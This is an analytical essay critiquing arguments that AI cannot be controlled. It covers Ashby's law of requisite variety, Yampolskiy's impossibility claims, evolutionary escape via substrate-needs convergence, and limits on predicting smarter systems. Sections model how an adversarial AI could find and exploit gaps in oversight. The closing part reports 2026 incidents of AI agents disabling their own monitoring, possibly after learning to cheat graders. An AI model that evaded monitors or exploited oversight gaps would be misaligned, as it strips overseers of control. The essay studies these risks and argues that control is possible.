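| Score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | 60.0% | 67.6% |

The loss figures come from the fitted formula. By that formula, even an infinitely large network trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of about 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's. Researchers who later reanalysed the data got somewhat different constants, so small differences between these losses mean little. But Chinchilla also outperformed Gopher in actual tests.

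Size still matters in the formula. A model with ten times Chinchilla's weights, trained on ten times as much text, would have a predicted loss of about 1.81. Training it would take about a hundred times as much computation, because the computation required grows with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens.

Ashby's distinction between capacity and selection explains why the weights, training text and computation all have to grow. A network with more weights has more possible settings, and some of them predict text better than any setting of a smaller network. Training has to find one of these settings, using the text as information about which are good and computation to carry out the search. As with the regulators on the dial, the number of bits in the weights sets only an upper limit on their mutual information with the training text. Random weights have no mutual information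 with the text, so an untrained network with 1.6 trillion weights would fail Li's test of facts as completely as a small untrained one.

### Comparing brains and models

Writers on AI have long compared computers with brains by counting operations and memory. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 1 billion instructions per second to do the work of the human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second. For memory, he assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, has one byte's worth of distinguishable states, which gives 800 trillion bits in total. He predicted that cheap machines would reach these levels in the 2020s.

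In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith compared four methods of estimating the computing power needed to perform tasks as well as the brain. He concluded that $10^{15}$ operations per second would more likely than not be enough, and that more than $10^{21}$ were unlikely to be necessary. A single Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform roughly $10^{15}$ low-precision operations per second. But Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software, which may be very hard to create, and training such a system could take much more computation than running it. Neuroscientists also disagree about how the brain processes information.

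Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, used the counts to make the opposite point. In 2023 interviews, he compared the brain's 100 trillion connections with the trillion or so in the largest language models. He said GPT-4 still knew far more than any one person, and suggested that its learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. His argument depends on the number of connections being a poor guide to how much a system has learned. It concerns breadth of knowledge, which is only one part of the intelligence that Legg and Hutter or Chollet tried to define.

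The brain is still much larger than the AI models whose sizes are public. The largest model in Li's comparison has 1.6 trillion weights, about one-sixtieth as many as the brain has synapses. At 16 bits per weight, it holds 25.6 trillion bits, about one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their best models. Li's rough estimates put several of them above the largest public one, but no published estimate puts any of them near 100 trillion weights. Someone who measured intelligence by the number of states would therefore have to rank a human overseer above every AI model of known size.

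That ranking depends on what the person chooses to count. By Moravec's figure, a hundred one-terabyte disks would match the brain's storage capacity. So would 32 copies of the 1.6-trillion-weight model, even though the 31 extra copies would add no information.

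## The argument that overseers need as many states as the AI

An AI system may one day have more internal states than a human brain, although none of publicly known size does yet. Some writers argue that people could not control such a system. They cite Ashby's law, a related theorem about models, or the fact that a system with fewer states cannot represent every state of one with more.

### Minds too large to understand

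In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, treated every possible mind as a computer program. A program is a string of binary digits, so it corresponds to a whole number. Each mind is therefore finite, but there are infinitely many of them, and some have far more states than a human mind. Yampolskiy concluded that people can never fully understand those minds. He repeated the passage in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) as evidence that people could not comprehend a superintelligence, an AI smarter than any person.

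His reason is the pigeonhole principle. If there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. Suppose an AI has a million states and an observer has a thousand. The observer must then represent some of the AI's states in the same way, so it cannot tell them all apart.

An observer with fewer states than the AI must represent some of the AI's states the same way, but this matters only if those states differ in a way the observer cares about. For example, a counter with a quadrillion binary digits, slightly more than Moravec's figure for the brain's memory, could add one every second and flash a light whenever the total is even. Anyone who has seen one flash can predict all the later ones, using only one bit of memory to keep track.

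That person understands the counter by a definition in Yampolskiy's 2014 paper, under which one mind understands how another functions when it can accurately predict what the other will do. The definition does not include the number of states, and his proof that there are infinitely many minds shows how little that number can matter. He starts with a mind that has a favourite number, copies it, adds one to the copy's favourite number, and repeats this without end. Minds far along the series need enormous memories to hold the number, and no person could recite it, but they are otherwise as easy to understand as the first.

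### From understanding to control

Yampolskiy's 2022 paper gathers impossibility results from more than a dozen fields, including economics, physics and computer science, and argues that together they rule out full control of advanced AI. His argument about variety comes under control theory and has two parts. First, he writes that Ashby showed a regulator needs a model of what it regulates, and that people cannot model a superintelligence. Second, he argues that a superintelligence would face an almost infinite range of situations, so it would have to create new knowledge to have the requisite variety to act safely. In his view, people could not control such systems, because limiting "the space of their creative outputs" would remove the variety the systems need to be safe.

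In the second part, the regulator is the AI, and variety means its range of responses to the world, so this part does not imply that overseers need as many states as the AI. Yampolskiy also doesn't treat variety as a guarantee of control, since he quotes a warning that an internal model and a sufficient range of responses are not enough to ensure effective regulation.

The first part relies on a theorem that Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970. Yampolskiy quotes their summary that a regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". Isomorphic things match part for part, so the summary seems to require a regulator with as many states as the system. Conant and Ashby proved something weaker. The simplest of the most successful regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system, but it may give that response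 to many other states too. In Ashby's game with five disturbances, a regulator could get *a* every time with one response to the first four and another to the fifth, so its "model" of the five disturbances would have two states.

Chin and colleagues also rely on the theorem, but they require only that the model capture the features necessary for control. An overseer's model of an AI would therefore have to distinguish only the situations that call for different responses. People might fail to build even that model, but the reason would be that they couldn't tell dangerous situations from safe ones, and counting the AI's states doesn't settle whether they can.

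Yampolskiy has other arguments that do not involve variety, so his conclusion could hold even if this one fails. One is the paradox that an AI required to follow every order literally cannot follow the order "Disobey!", because obeying it would be disobedience. This proves that no system can obey every possible order, but it does not affect an overseer who never gives that order.

Yampolskiy argues that a person cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, because anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would therefore be equally intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. He adds that this does not rule out predictions that are better than chance. An overseer may also need to predict only something much narrower, such as whether a payment will exceed a limit.

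A third argument starts from Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial behaviour. Yampolskiy accepts that designers could in theory avoid the problem by building a particular program that has the property they want, but he doubts that they will. A leading AI conference may draw more than 10,000 people, and its safety workshop about 100. He estimates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, the chance that people designing for safety would build the first general AI would be at most about 9%. This is a claim about who builds AI, so more safety research would weaken it.

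### The queen's dilemma

*The Queen's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a chess game in which an AI plays White against a team of a human and a second AI. The human may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six on a die. The AI partner moves on all other turns. If the human tells the partner to put winning above everything else, and the partner plays much better than the human, it may position Black's pieces so that the queen can do little harm. The human then keeps the right to move but has less and less influence on the game.

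In this example, the human loses influence because the partner is good at chess and is instructed to win at all costs. Extra memory would increase the difference only if it made the partner play better. A commenter also pointed out that the human seems to want some say in the game as well as a win. A partner that fully shared the human's goals would take this into account.

The post lists related ideas, including Ashby's law, which it says "suggests fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems". The same commenter asked how the law suggests this. They had found the law in its counting form, and guessed that the human was the regulator and the AI the source of disturbances. They also asked how the author saw capability in terms of variety.

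The author answered with Ashby's point that a regulator's channel capacity limits how well it can regulate. If the world were full of advanced AIs, they would produce disturbances, and people would need a large enough channel for corrections to keep those disturbances from reaching what they wanted to preserve. The author compared this with the way a species keeps disturbances in its surroundings from reaching its genes.

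This is a sound use of the law, but it doesn't connect capability with variety. A more capable system may produce more disturbances or fewer. A faulty robot arm that jerks about at random creates a much wider range of problems for the people near it than an accurate one. To apply the author's version, we would have to estimate how many bits of correction per second the AIs' effects require and how many bits per second people can supply. *Requisite Variety*, another LessWrong post, uses the law similarly. It compares the number of different actions people can take with the number that possible problems would require, and concludes that people must greatly increase their cognitive "throughput" or eventually give up control. That conclusion depends on how much people can attend to and judge, not on an AI's internal states.

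### How responses became states

Many descriptions of Ashby's law compare different quantities from the ones in his proof. *The CASE Framework* (2026), which proposes a way for companies to govern AI agents, compares responses with disturbances, as Ashby did. It requires a regulator's responses to have as much variety as the disturbances they must absorb, but it omits the law's condition.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) compares state spaces instead. It presents the law as a theorem that complete control of an environment E by a regulator R requires

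$$V(R) \ge V(E),$$

and explains that a regulator whose state space is smaller than its environment's cannot neutralize all disturbances. If "state space" means everything the regulator and the environment could be, this is false. A thermostat has a far smaller state space than the room it heats. The same paper also gives a version based on information, in which any disturbance entropy beyond the capacity of the regulator's channel must show up in the output. That version is much closer to Ashby's, and it implies nothing about the size of the regulator's state space beyond the minimum that such a channel needs.

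Other restatements use the word "complexity". *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025) says that a system must have enough internal complexity to handle the complexity of possible disruptions. *Complexity Control* (Mahmoodi, Kerick and colleagues, 2024) states Ashby's law as the claim that any system governing a larger complex system must have a comparable degree of complexity. It measures complexity by the timing of certain events, such as events in brain signals. The probability of a wait of length $\tau$ between events falls in proportion to $\tau^{-\mu}$, and the exponent $\mu$, which lies between 1 and 3, is the measure. Two systems of very different sizes can have the same $\mu$, and this version of the law no longer involves a number of responses, disturbances or states.

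Baker, Garvey and colleagues (2020) give the most literal version in *Vehicle Guidance and Tracking Systems*, a paper by students at Rowan University. They write that a control mechanism must be able to contain more states than the thing it controls. But when they apply this rule to Aegis, the US Navy's missile-defence system, they check whether there is a type of missile for each type of threat, which correctly compares responses with disturbances.

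The confusion arises easily because "the variety of the regulator" can mean the variety of its responses or of its internal states. A simple thermostat, the standard example, has two states and two responses, so it does not show the difference.

### The argument in four steps

The comparison of minds and the restated law can be combined into one argument:

1. The AI has more states than its overseers.
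2. A regulator needs at least as many states as whatever it regulates.
3. So the overseers cannot control the AI.
4. So the AI will escape their control.

Yampolskiy doesn't set out his case in this form, and *The Queen's Dilemma* relies on channel capacity instead of the second premise. But anyone who reads the restatements literally and believes that AI will outgrow the brain has the first three steps of the argument. The fourth needs further assumptions about what an AI does when control is imperfect.

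The first premise is not yet true of any AI model of known size, but anyone can make it true or false by buying storage. If a company connected several hundred disks of random bits to an existing model, the combined system would have more states than its human overseer, but it could do nothing new. The overseer could then buy a thousand disks and have more states again. If the second premise were right, the overseer would lose control of the AI when the company connected its disks and regain it by buying more.

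### The role of acceptable outcomes

Premise 2 fails because it leaves out the goal. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, a goal can be a set of acceptable states of the world, and the number of responses the regulator needs depends on the size of that set.

Let $D$ be the number of possible disturbances, $R$ the number of responses, and $A$ the number of acceptable outcomes. Where the law's condition holds, a single response can turn at most one disturbance into each acceptable outcome, so it can deal with at most $A$ disturbances. With $R$ responses, the regulator can deal with at most $R \times A$. If it has to deal with every disturbance, then

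$$R \times A \ge D.$$

Suppose an overseer with 100 responses faces a million possible disturbances. If 10,000 outcomes are acceptable, the overseer may be able to handle every disturbance, because 100 × 10,000 is a million. If only one outcome is acceptable, the overseer can handle at most 100 disturbances, or one in 10,000. Handling all of them would take a million responses.

| Acceptable outcomes | Fewest responses for a million disturbances | The same in bits |
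|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |

A larger dial shows that the overseer with 100 responses can succeed. It has a million positions, from 0 to 999,999, and a disturbance pushes the pointer from 0 to any of them. The overseer can turn it back by 0, 10,000, 20,000 and so on up to 990,000 places, and any position from 0 to 9,999 is acceptable. If the pointer is at 437,912, the overseer turns it back 430,000 places to 7,912. The overseer has to read only the first two of the six digits to choose a response. An overseer who reads only those digits can't distinguish the 10,000 disturbances that share them, as the pigeonhole principle requires, but they all need the same response.

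Satisfying the inequality is necessary but not sufficient. An overseer who chose among the 100 responses at random would succeed 1% of the time. The responses also have to suit the acceptable outcomes. Suppose the 10,000 acceptable positions were instead the multiples of 100. Turning the pointer by a multiple of 10,000 never changes its last two digits, so the overseer would succeed only if the push itself was a multiple of 100, which happens 1% of the time. An overseer who could turn the pointer back by 0 to 99 places would always succeed, though $D$, $R$ and $A$ are the same for both overseers.

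The number of states inside the source of the disturbances is not one of these quantities. It matters only because it limits $D$, since a machine cannot produce more distinct outputs than its states allow. If an AI answers one question with yes or no, it can produce at most two disturbances, however many states it has. A low count of states can therefore reassure an overseer. Yampolskiy's example of an AI that people can fully control and verify is a program that plays tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check completely. A high count doesn't show that an AI is hard to control, because many states may lead to the same output.

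The argument still fails if it counts possible outputs instead of states. Llama-7B chooses each token from 32,000, so the number of possible texts of 1,000 tokens is about 2 to the power of 15,000. No overseer has that many responses, but a program that picked tokens at random could produce any of those texts too. Most of them are gibberish, and many of the rest differ only in wording. $D$ should count them separately only to the extent that they would cause different problems if nobody acted.

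Ashby's condition also fails for some of the overseer's most useful responses. Suppose an AI drafts replies to customers, and an employee can either send or discard each draft. Discarding has the same outcome for every draft, because the customer receives nothing. If a single response can turn up to $k$ disturbances into the same outcome, the requirement becomes $R \times A \times k \ge D$. If there are a million possible drafts, $k$ is a million, and one response is enough to prevent all of them from causing harm.

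Discarding every draft would make the AI useless, so the employee also has to recognise good ones. Deciding whether to keep or discard a draft takes at most one bit of information, however many drafts are possible and however large the AI is. Making that decision correctly may still be very hard if the flaws are subtle.

### Gases and warehouses

A spring-loaded safety valve, which is either open or shut, keeps the pressure in a tank below a set limit. The second premise implies that no person or brain-sized machine could control even a litre of air, which holds about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules. If we record only which half of the container each molecule is in, the air has $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ bits of variety, about 30 million times Moravec's figure for the brain's memory. The valve needs very few responses because an enormous number of arrangements of the molecules have an acceptable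 pressure, which makes $A$ very large.

The number of responses a controller needs depends on the means as well as the goal. Maxwell's demon would need at least one bit of information per molecule to sort all the air into one half of the container. A piston can push it all there in one movement without information about any molecule, although this takes energy.

The same result holds for disks filled with random data. A warehouse with 200 one-terabyte disks holds 1,600 trillion bits, twice Moravec's figure. A guard can lock the door or cut the power without knowing any of the data, and a technician with a strong enough magnet can erase every disk by the same procedure, whatever it contains.

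A defender of the argument could reply that air molecules and disks don't try to defeat anyone, while an AI might. That difference is real, but it isn't about the number of states, and the second premise doesn't mention it. An adversary is dangerous because it selects the actions that its overseers handle worst. A small program that does this well would be harder to control than the warehouse. The argument therefore needs a premise about selection if it is to apply to AI and not to air, and its conclusion would depend mostly on that premise.

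### What it means to control an AI

The third step, that overseers cannot control the AI, also depends on what counts as control. In control theory, a system is controllable if a control signal can move it around its entire configuration space. A thermostat can keep a room warm, but it cannot do this to the room's air. Yampolskiy reports this definition and adds a demanding one of his own, in which complete control over intelligence requires that people can set "every relevant aspect" of it precisely, for example by limiting its IQ to between 70 and 80. His proof also concerns whether safety and control can be achieved together with 100% certainty.

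Definitions like these make the set of acceptable outcomes very small, so the inequality requires a very large number of responses. Ashby's regulator has an easier task, because it only has to keep the outcome within a set that may be large. Chin and colleagues go further and do not require people to control AI systems at all, only to remain able to achieve their own goals, such as a reliable supply of food. They also treat control as a matter of degree and level, so a person can lose control over details and keep it over the result. For example, a bank that could not follow how an AI picked its investments could still limit how much money the AI moved in a day.

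Even if the overseers have too few responses to handle every disturbance, the inequality implies only that they will fail against some. With 100 responses and 1,000 acceptable outcomes, they could deal with up to 100,000 of a million disturbances. If some disturbances are much more common than others, those 100,000 might include nearly all that ever occur. Yampolskiy would object that there is "no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's existence may be at stake. He is right that a high success rate means little if the rare failures are catastrophic. But that is a reason to find out which disturbances the overseers cannot handle, and comparing state counts doesn't show which those are.

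### Limits on content and limits on effects

The best part of Yampolskiy's argument about variety is his claim that people cannot limit an AI's outputs without losing what makes it useful. He summarizes it as "unrestricted intelligence cannot be controlled and restricted intelligence cannot outperform". He thinks capability and control always trade off against each other.

Part of his reasoning is that narrow AI has a finite number of choices, so people could in principle correct every mistake, while a general AI has infinitely many. But chess has a finite number of positions, and there are still far too many to check case by case. A proof can also cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that divides any whole number by 10 and reports the remainder always reports a digit from 0 to 9. Checking the safety of a general AI would be much harder,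 but having infinitely many choices doesn't by itself make that impossible.

Limiting what an AI can produce also differs from limiting what its outputs can do. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) lists control methods proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and two of them illustrate the difference. Stunting means running an AI on inferior hardware or with inferior data, which would reduce the number of its internal states and probably also the quality of its ideas. Boxing means containing the AI physically or informationally by limiting the sensors and actuators through which it detects and affects the world. This can reduce $D$ without changing the AI's internal states, because outputs that can no longer reach anything important cease to be separate disturbances.

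For example, an AI could write proofs in a formal language and submit them to a library of theorems. A short checking program, with far fewer states than the AI and only two responses, would accept valid proofs and reject all others. The AI could write any proof it liked, including proofs that no person could find, but it could not add a false theorem to the library unless the checker had a flaw.

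A hospital might let an AI adjust a drug pump however it judged best, with a mechanical limit on the flow rate. The limit would prevent a massive overdose even if doctors had not foreseen the mistake that would cause it. But it would not prevent the AI from giving too little of the drug or choosing the wrong one, because a limit on effects covers only the harms that someone designed it for.

Yampolskiy's point holds where useful and harmful effects come from the same kind of action. An AI that protects an electricity grid during storms may need to be able to disconnect any line. If engineers allowed it to disconnect only half the lines, it could not isolate a fault on the others. Ashby's law applies to this AI as a regulator, and the limit would remove responses it needs. Yet the engineers could still deny it access to email, bank accounts and other grids without hindering its work. How much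 a limit reduces an AI's usefulness therefore depends on the task and the restriction. Yampolskiy himself recommends research on collections of powerful narrow AIs, in the hope of trading some generality for safety while keeping superhuman performance in certain domains.

He also doubts that boxing could hold a superintelligence. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called a truly leakproof system, one that lets no information out, "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI that can tell people nothing is of no use to them, and anything it tells them may change what they do. The proof checker avoids this problem because the library accepts only AI proofs that pass a mechanical test. No such test exists for advice to a government. The effects of advice depend on what officials do with it, so limiting those effects would require limits on the officials' decisions as well as on the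 AI.

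## From imperfect control to escape

If overseers have too few responses, it follows only that they will sometimes fail to control the AI. The four-step argument from variety goes further and concludes that the AI will escape their control. A heater that is too weak for the coldest night of the year leaves the room cold that night, but it regulates the room again when the weather warms up.

Two more things, which the law doesn't cover, have to happen before an AI escapes. The AI has to produce one of the disturbances that its overseers can't handle, and the result has to last, for example because it removes the responses they would have used next.

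### Ten gaps among 1,024 actions

Imagine an AI that can take 1,024 different actions, and overseers who have an effective answer to all but ten of them. Call those ten actions gaps. The overseers have covered 99% of the possibilities, but how often the AI gets past them depends on how it chooses:

| How the AI chooses | Actions available | Chance of hitting a gap on one try |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,024 | 1% |
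| At random, after gaining 1,024 more actions that the overseers can answer | 2,048 | 0.5% |
| From a list made by an unreliable gap detector | 1,024 | 8% |
| By identifying the gaps | 1,024 | 100% |
| At random, from two actions that are both gaps | 2 | 100% |

The unreliable detector flags 90% of the gaps, but also 10% of the actions that the overseers can answer. It therefore flags about 9 gaps and 101 other actions. An AI that picks from the flagged actions is eight times as likely to find a gap as one that picks blindly, but it still usually fails.

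Reliably hitting a gap takes $\log_2(1024/10)$, or about 6.7 bits of selection. The AI could get this information by studying its overseers or remembering what worked before. Unless the AI with two actions was lucky, something else must have selected those actions. Two different actions picked at random from the 1,024 would both be gaps only about once in 11,600 times.

Now suppose the overseers close nine of the ten gaps. The random AI's chance of success falls from 1% to 0.1% per try, but the AI that can identify gaps still succeeds every time, because it needs only one. This is the main difference between random disturbances and an opponent. An engineer protecting a building against the weather can accept a small chance of a very rare storm, but an opponent can cause the rare case whenever it likes.

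Having more actions can still help an opponent that can tell which ones will work. Suppose there are ten gaps again, but before every try the overseers choose at random which actions to leave uncovered. The AI with two fixed actions now succeeds about 1% of the time instead of always. An AI that can identify the new gaps succeeds whenever at least one of them is among its actions. With 100 actions it would succeed 64% of the time, with 512 it would succeed 99.9% of the time, and with 1,015 it would always succeed. An AI that picked blindly would succeed about 1% of the time with any of these numbers of actions.

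### What repetition adds

A random AI becomes much more dangerous if it can keep trying. Its chance of hitting at least one gap in 100 independent tries is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{10}{1024}\right)^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

After 470 tries the chance of hitting a gap is 99%. If a thousand copies of the AI each acted once, independently, at least one would almost certainly hit a gap. The attempts have to vary, because an AI that picked one action at random and repeated it 100 times would still have only a 1% chance. An AI without any intelligence can therefore beat its overseers if it makes enough varied attempts. This is the biggest concession that a critic of the argument from variety has to make.

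The concession is about varied actions, which a small program with a source of random numbers can produce. The AI's chance of escape also depends on how many attempts the overseers allow. If they shut it down after three, its chance would be 2.9%.

An AI can also hit a gap without escaping. Suppose that only one of the ten gaps would permanently disable the overseers' responses, while the other nine would cause damage that they could repair. The random AI's chance of finding that one gap in 100 tries is 9%. After hitting any of the other nine, it would still choose at random, with the same 1% chance of hitting a gap on its next try. To do better, it would need some way to keep the action that worked.

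### Evolution among machines

Evolution keeps what works without anyone having to understand why. Forrest Landry, who writes on metaphysics, and Remmelt Ellen, whom Landry mentors, base an argument about AI on this fact. They call the argument substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the physical material a system is made of, such as silicon for a computer or living tissue for a person.

The argument concerns what *Deconfusing AI and evolution* calls fully autonomous AI. This is machinery that keeps learning and maintains and replaces its own parts without human help, including the mines, chip factories and power stations it depends on. No such system exists, and Ellen doesn't expect one in the next few years. He also mentions an argument that companies may never build one because human workers are cheaper and more adaptable.

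In Ellen's argument, the system has to keep making new parts because hardware wears out, and its code keeps changing as it learns, so both the parts and the code vary. Some variants affect the world in ways that help them last longer or spread, so they become more common. A controller can suppress harmful variants only if it can detect their effects, predict where they lead and correct them, but its signals reach only a tiny part of what the machinery does. Selection works through all of the machinery's effects, including those nobody measures. Over time, the surviving variants are the ones that create conditions that suit machines. Machines can tolerate conditions that would kill people, and making them requires extremes such as the 1,400°C needed to melt silicon. Ellen concludes that the machinery would eventually make the Earth unlivable for humans, even if its designers had given it good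 goals.

This argument doesn't require an AI to have more states than its overseers, or to want to defeat them. Ellen gives the example of *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces in cats. Infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cat urine, so cats eat them and the parasite reaches its next host. The parasite is far simpler than the rat. It resembles the AI with two actions that are both gaps, and evolution found the gap it exploits.

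### Variation and retention

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection, which *The Selfish Machine* lists as variation, differences in fitness, and heritability. Random variation satisfies only the first. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems developed in a competitive economy will meet all three.

We can add the other two to the example with 1,024 actions. Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts, and each takes an action at random. About ten will hit gaps. If the controller replaces every part from a master copy after each round, about ten will hit gaps in every round. Suppose instead that each part that hit a gap keeps its action and makes one copy of itself per round, replacing an ordinary part. Ten parts become 20, then 40, and after seven rounds they make up the whole machine. Both cases have the same variation, but only the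 second has retention.

The controller doesn't have to catch every such part. If it removes a share $q$ of them each round before the rest double, their number changes by a factor of $2(1-q)$ per round. Their number grows by 20% a round if the controller catches 40% of them, and shrinks by 20% a round if it catches 60%. The outcome depends on whether the controller removes variants faster than they spread. We can't tell whether it does by comparing the range of effects that evolution can act on with the range that a controller can restrict.

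Ellen replies that the variants the controller can detect disappear, so only undetectable ones spread, and for those $q$ is zero. A single undetectable part that doubled every round would become 1,024 parts in ten rounds. He points out that attackers can already hide a harmful behaviour in a neural network so well that finding it is computationally infeasible.

But a controller that replaces every part from a master copy doesn't need to detect anything. Ellen accepts that this works for data that shouldn't change, for example to correct a bit that a cosmic ray has flipped. If each of three stored copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error in a given bit, and the errors are independent, the chance that the majority value is wrong is about three in a trillion. He objects that a fully autonomous AI has to keep learning to survive in a changing world, so it can't keep returning to an old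 version of itself.

A reader of his post suggested a compromise in which an unchanging core, protected by redundant copies, would control simpler machines that do change. Ellen doubts that any controller could work this way. He thinks it would have to keep learning to predict the effects of new code in new surroundings, so something would have to correct the controller's errors, then that thing's errors, and so on. An unchanging core would avoid this regress, but it might misjudge situations that its designers didn't foresee. Nobody has shown that such a core is possible, but the argument needs a proof that it is impossible.

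### What remains unproved

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary of the argument that Will Petillo wrote with Ellen's help, divides it into nine steps. The fifth is that, to preserve its goals against evolution, an AI would need more control than any system could have. Petillo says that proving this is beyond the scope of his post, which aims only to show that the argument is plausible. Ellen agreed that this step is the main crux. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, he replied that people first had to understand the overall shape of the argument, which took long conversations. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, nevertheless presents the argument as showing that a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is "impossible in principle".

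Petillo supports the fifth step by contrasting two physical systems. In a gas, the molecules' erratic movements average out, so we can predict the pressure without following each molecule. When three bodies orbit one another, small errors in measuring their positions grow until any forecast fails. If the world is more like the three bodies, he argues, even a very good model will not let an AI control its own effects for long. But whether errors grow depends partly on what people build. A thermostat makes a room's temperature more predictable, and an AI could avoid some actions whose effects it can't predict.

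In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one reader similarly objected that engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and use extra resources for backups so that small errors cancel out. Landry answered that a Boeing aircraft lost a door in flight even after two earlier crashes had led to closer oversight. He argued that control usually works but will not work in every circumstance, because some important detail will always lie outside the model. That is a good reason to expect failures. But a fault in an aircraft doesn't copy itself, so the example doesn't show that failures accumulate through selection, as the fifth step requires.

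The argument also lacks a timescale. Selection that took a billion years would matter much less than selection that took a century. Ellen estimates that humans would go extinct at most hundreds of years after fully autonomous AI arrives, because machines can copy code almost instantly and could reuse existing technology. He admits he hasn't calculated the rates. In support, he cites a projection that if energy use keeps growing as it has over the past thousand years, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. That projection covers all technology and would give the same date even if machines never evolved.

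Ellen's case that some selection would occur is stronger. He argues that selection could be absent only if none of the enormous number of variants ever had the slightest advantage. When a reader asked why a single superintelligence would evolve at all, the answer was that its parts are themselves a population. This is plausible, but some selection is not enough. Human bodies are populations of cells that vary and reproduce, and cancers do arise, yet most people live for decades because their bodies suppress most of the cells that could become cancerous. Petillo uses the same comparison, but doesn't try to settle whether an AI would do better or worse than the immune system, which he calls a question about likelihood.

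Another reader proposed that an AI that truly cared about people would shut itself down if it worked out that it could not stay safe, as a villager bitten by a werewolf might kill himself to save his village. Landry replied that this assumes the AI was aligned to begin with, stayed aligned long enough to act, and had no other goal it would rather pursue.

### Predicting a more intelligent system

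If overseers could predict which gap an AI was about to use, they could prepare a response. In an essay for a competition run by the funder Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people may never be able to make such predictions about a system more intelligent than themselves. They call this the prediction problem. Their main argument starts from the AI's superior intelligence and doesn't depend on counting states.

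They describe safety as keeping outcomes within a target set, much like Ashby's acceptable outcomes. They accept that overseers who knew an AI's goal wouldn't need to predict each of its actions, but they argue that knowing the goal already requires predicting its behaviour. For example, a robot trained to find a red square in a maze may have learned to look for the square or to prefer red floors, and its success in the maze doesn't show which. If it prefers red floors and someone gives it red paint, it might paint the whole floor.

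Their argument that prediction may be impossible has two premises:

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty, because it has to weigh the reasons to find out which way they point.
2. If a method existed for predicting with certainty whether a highly intelligent AI would be safe, the AI could apply it to itself, and so predict the results of its deliberations about unsafe actions.

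They therefore conclude that no such method exists. They defend the second premise by arguing that the method would have to be simpler than the AI, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could run anything much simpler than itself.

They offer no proof of the first premise, which they consider intuitively plausible. The premise is much more convincing for exact results than for limits on results. A chess program has to search to determine which move it will make, but its designer can guarantee in advance that the move will be legal. A safety method needs a guarantee of this kind, and nothing about deliberation rules one out. Such a guarantee is easy to give for chess because the rules define a legal move exactly. It would be much harder to give for an AI acting in the world, because whether an action causes harm may depend on facts that neither the AI nor its designers know.

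Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that their argument doesn't apply to predictions that are only probably right, like the everyday prediction that you won't have ice cream for dinner. They doubt that probabilistic predictions would be good enough when the stakes are so high, and want any method to come with a proven margin of error. They add that such predictions may fail because of Conant and Ashby's theorem. They take the theorem to mean that a controller must be about as complex as the AI, but it allows a much simpler model.

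They are more careful about the result, which follows from Rice's theorem, that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary AI is safe. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator either, yet engineers build reliable calculators. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that the proof does not rule out methods that work on particular kinds of AI, and that whoever builds a highly intelligent system has to show that it is one of those kinds.

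This burden of proof remains even if the argument from variety is wrong. Refuting that argument removes one reason to think people can't control AI, but gives no reason to think they can. An AI with fewer states than a human brain could still find gaps in its oversight that its overseers might not know about.

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside the scope their developers had permitted, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) and Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026). The possible causes that developers and outside researchers named in these reports include agents treating routine instructions as permission, persisting too hard with a task, and having earned rewards in training for cheating that automated graders missed. All of these concern how the agents came to choose their actions. The Korea Times'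 *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI is still investigating the two most recent cases to find out whether its models were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring.

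## Limits on how much human overseers can judge

Overseers who have the right response to every problem can still run out of time to give it. A manager who approves or rejects expense claims needs only two responses, but if each claim takes her a minute, she can decide at most 60 an hour. The argument from variety holds when it compares the number of judgements people can make in a given time with the number that an AI's actions require. This comparison doesn't involve the AI's internal states.

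### Buttons and rooms

The LessWrong author who warned about people's cognitive "throughput" explains Ashby's law with a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot's owner has four rooms, but the remote control has only one button, which sends the robot to the living room. The seller replaces it with a two-button remote, and later with a three-button one. If each button stands for one room, the owner knows without trying the last remote that it can't send the robot to all four rooms.

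The author then defines requisite variety. A response is appropriate to a disturbance if it leads to an acceptable outcome, and a set of responses controls a set of disturbances if it contains an appropriate response to each of them. The requisite variety is the size of the smallest set that controls the disturbances. It is four for the robot. In Ashby's game with five disturbances and four responses, it is two when the target is *a*. Unlike the simple count in the law, this definition depends on which outcomes are acceptable.

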